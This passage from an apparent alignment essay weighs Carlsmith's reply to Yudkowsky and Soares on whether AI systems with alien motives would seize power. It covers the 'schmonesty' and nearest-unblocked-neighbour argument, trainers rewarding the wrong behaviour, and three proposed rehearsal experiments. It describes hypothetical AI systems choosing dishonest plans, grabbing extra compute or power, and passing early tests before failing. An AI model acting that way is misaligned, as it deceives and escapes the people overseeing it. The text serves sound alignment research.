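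This argument is itself an analogy, with evolution as its source, and it meets Bartha's first condition fairly well. Several motives can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, as they did for the CoinRun agent when the coin moved. The disagreement is about a critical disanalogy. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it directly. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before developers start to shape their behaviour, and Carlsmith thinks this makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. But understanding honesty doesn't guarantee valuing it, so the analogy is weaker but still holds.

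Another objection is that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers watch what they are producing and can change course. Careful selective breeding for friendliness might be a closer comparison, and it could plausibly work up to abilities far beyond present human ones. In reply to a related point, MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random than natural selection but argues that both settle on simple solutions that are just good enough, then build on them. The comparison with evolution therefore makes failure plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene. The comparison couldn't support that figure alone, but they have other reasons for it, including how little anyone understands about what happens inside neural networks.

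### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic shortly after writing this reply, accepts that AI motives may well be alien but denies that disaster follows. The three premises describe a system that pursues its preferred long-term outcome as hard as it can. Such a system would need almost perfect values. Developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects any action that would take power from humans. The alternative is less demanding because the system has to recognise forbidden actions but doesn't need to work out what the best possible universe would be like.

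Carlsmith compares refusing to go rogue to recognising pictures of cats, and remaking the world according to a set of values to producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers represent cats differently from how people do, and can be fooled by some specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Producing the most cat-like image is harder, because any flaw in the classifier's representation of a cat then shapes the result.

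The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose one system values honesty, and another values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second system is harder to predict, but it may still be honest on the dangerous inputs. People's concepts of honesty also differ. Bob and Sally may agree about everyday cases and disagree about strange hypothetical ones, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an emergency where Sally would tell the truth. Carlsmith concludes that alien motives guarantee odd behaviour on some inputs, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the system to seize power on particular inputs.

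Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might be able to keep training each system at its new level of ability on the kind of work it will do.

The comparison with cats is weakest where a system has something to gain from a mistake. A classifier gets nothing for mislabelling a cat. A system with an ambitious task may gain a great deal from a plan that schmonesty allows and honesty forbids. Suppose the two concepts disagree about one plan in 1,000. A system that considers a single plan will almost never meet a disagreement. If it considers 1,000 unrelated plans, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is

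1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%,

and if that plan promises the best results, the system will choose it. Carlsmith lists this among the main unsolved problems, under its usual name of "nearest unblocked neighbour". Making the system care more about honesty isn't a simple remedy. If it cares too little, the gains from lying will win, and if it cares too much, it may become so afraid of saying anything false that it is useless.

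Carlsmith's reply is therefore most convincing for systems of intermediate ability that have few routes to power, which are also the systems Carlsmith most wants to use for safety research. It is less convincing for superintelligence, and Carlsmith agrees that relying on alien motives there would be extremely dangerous. The calculation also suggests that rehearsing with randomly chosen scenarios will rarely reveal where honesty and schmonesty differ. Developers need to search for those differences as hard as the system itself might, which is a good reason to use Herd's adversarial scenarios.

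### When trainers misjudge good behaviour

Rehearsal also depends on trainers being able to tell good behaviour from bad. An argument from 2026 is that they often can't, even in familiar settings. A system that cared about its users might tell its graders things they didn't want to hear, or ask whether a task was worth doing, and the graders might mark it down for both. Training would then favour a system with slightly different motives that earned higher marks, even if everyone involved was careful.

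Mistakes in an AI system's skills are easier to correct than mistakes in its values. A driver with a wrong map eventually meets a barrier, even if the driving instructor trusts the map, but can't learn from the road that the destination is wrong. A system that examines its own values has to judge them by the values it already has. It might want the values its trainers intended and correct itself towards those, but the trainers would have to instil that wish first.

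If this is right, the problem starts at Carlsmith's first step, and more rehearsal would only repeat the graders' mistakes. The problem would be worst in new settings, where graders know least about what good behaviour looks like. For example, they would struggle to grade a system's treatment of Armstrong's teddy bears.

The argument doesn't show how much harm these errors do. Carlsmith notes that rewarding a model for cheating won't necessarily produce one that tries to take over the world, though nobody knows which training mistakes lead to which kinds of misconduct. The encouraging results of alignment training don't settle the question either, because the people and models that grade the tests may have the same blind spots as those that graded the training. If so, a high score shows only that the two sets of graders agree.

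### Rehearsing for concepts nobody has

By Bartha's standard, a rehearsal prepares a system for an event if the two share the features that determine the right response. Instructors know what these features are for an engine failure, but people can only guess at a few for transformative change. A system might be able to take power that nobody could take back. The people entitled to give it orders might disagree, or it might be unclear who they are. A being might appear that fits no existing moral category, or events might move too fast for the institutions that ought to decide what to do.

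Developers can build scenarios around these features without predicting any particular technology. They could set one in a medieval kingdom, another in a hospital and a third on an invented planet, so that only the underlying problem stays the same.

Practice scenarios could go a little further by introducing a form of property, personhood or government that no society has had, and explaining it as the story goes on. But writers make new concepts out of old ones, so their inventions may resemble each other more than any of them resembles what happens. For situations nobody has imagined, an AI system can only practice noticing that its concepts no longer fit and then doing something people have already judged safe.

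### Three experiments

A first experiment would test models on a whole kind of novelty left out of their practice, whereas the Dolphins example leaves out one more group of fans. Researchers would give copies of one model the same material to read, so that all had the same knowledge. One set of copies would also rehearse three of the four kinds of novelty described at the start, such as new combinations and cases beyond the known range. A second set would do no rehearsal, and a third would practise only noticing that something was wrong and stopping. Researchers would then test all the copies on the fourth kind, and repeat the experiment with each kind left out in turn. People could do the same in unfamiliar games. If the kinds of practice that helped people most also helped models most, the human evidence would deserve more weight than it has now.

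A second experiment would test whether rehearsed behavior lasts as a model becomes much more capable. Researchers would train a small model to leave alone the button that gives extra computing power, which is a harmless temptation. They would then train it much further in mathematics, programming and long tasks without mentioning the button again, and test it along the way with temptations it had not rehearsed. They would compare it with a copy trained to leave the button alone only after becoming more capable, and with another never trained to do so. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a model that leaves a button alone in a sandbox may still take real power when it can.

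A third experiment would test a model on concepts it lacks. Researchers would train a model only on text written up to 1925 and rehearse it on the dilemmas of that time. They would then describe nuclear weapons, organ transplants and the internet to it, and ask what would follow from them and what people should do. They could check its predictions against history. People today would grade its advice, and so would other models that knew nothing written after 1925. The disagreements between the two groups would give a rough measure of how often trainers reward the wrong behaviour when the future is strange to them. The model would be weak because less text survives from before 1925. People today may also be wrong about some of the answers.

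| Experiment | Result in favour of rehearsal | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a kind of novelty | Rehearsed copies choose better than copies that only read, and stop just as often when they should | They choose no better, or they stop less often |
| Rehearse, then raise capability | The model keeps resisting new temptations, or fails gradually enough for early tests to give warning | It passes every early test, then suddenly fails |
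| Train on text up to 1925 | Graders limited to 1925 mostly prefer the advice that people prefer today | They often prefer advice that people today reject |

All three experiments test the model only on safe inputs. Good results would be a reason to expect less trouble on dangerous inputs, but a developer would still have to rely on the system the first time it handled them, without having tested it on them.
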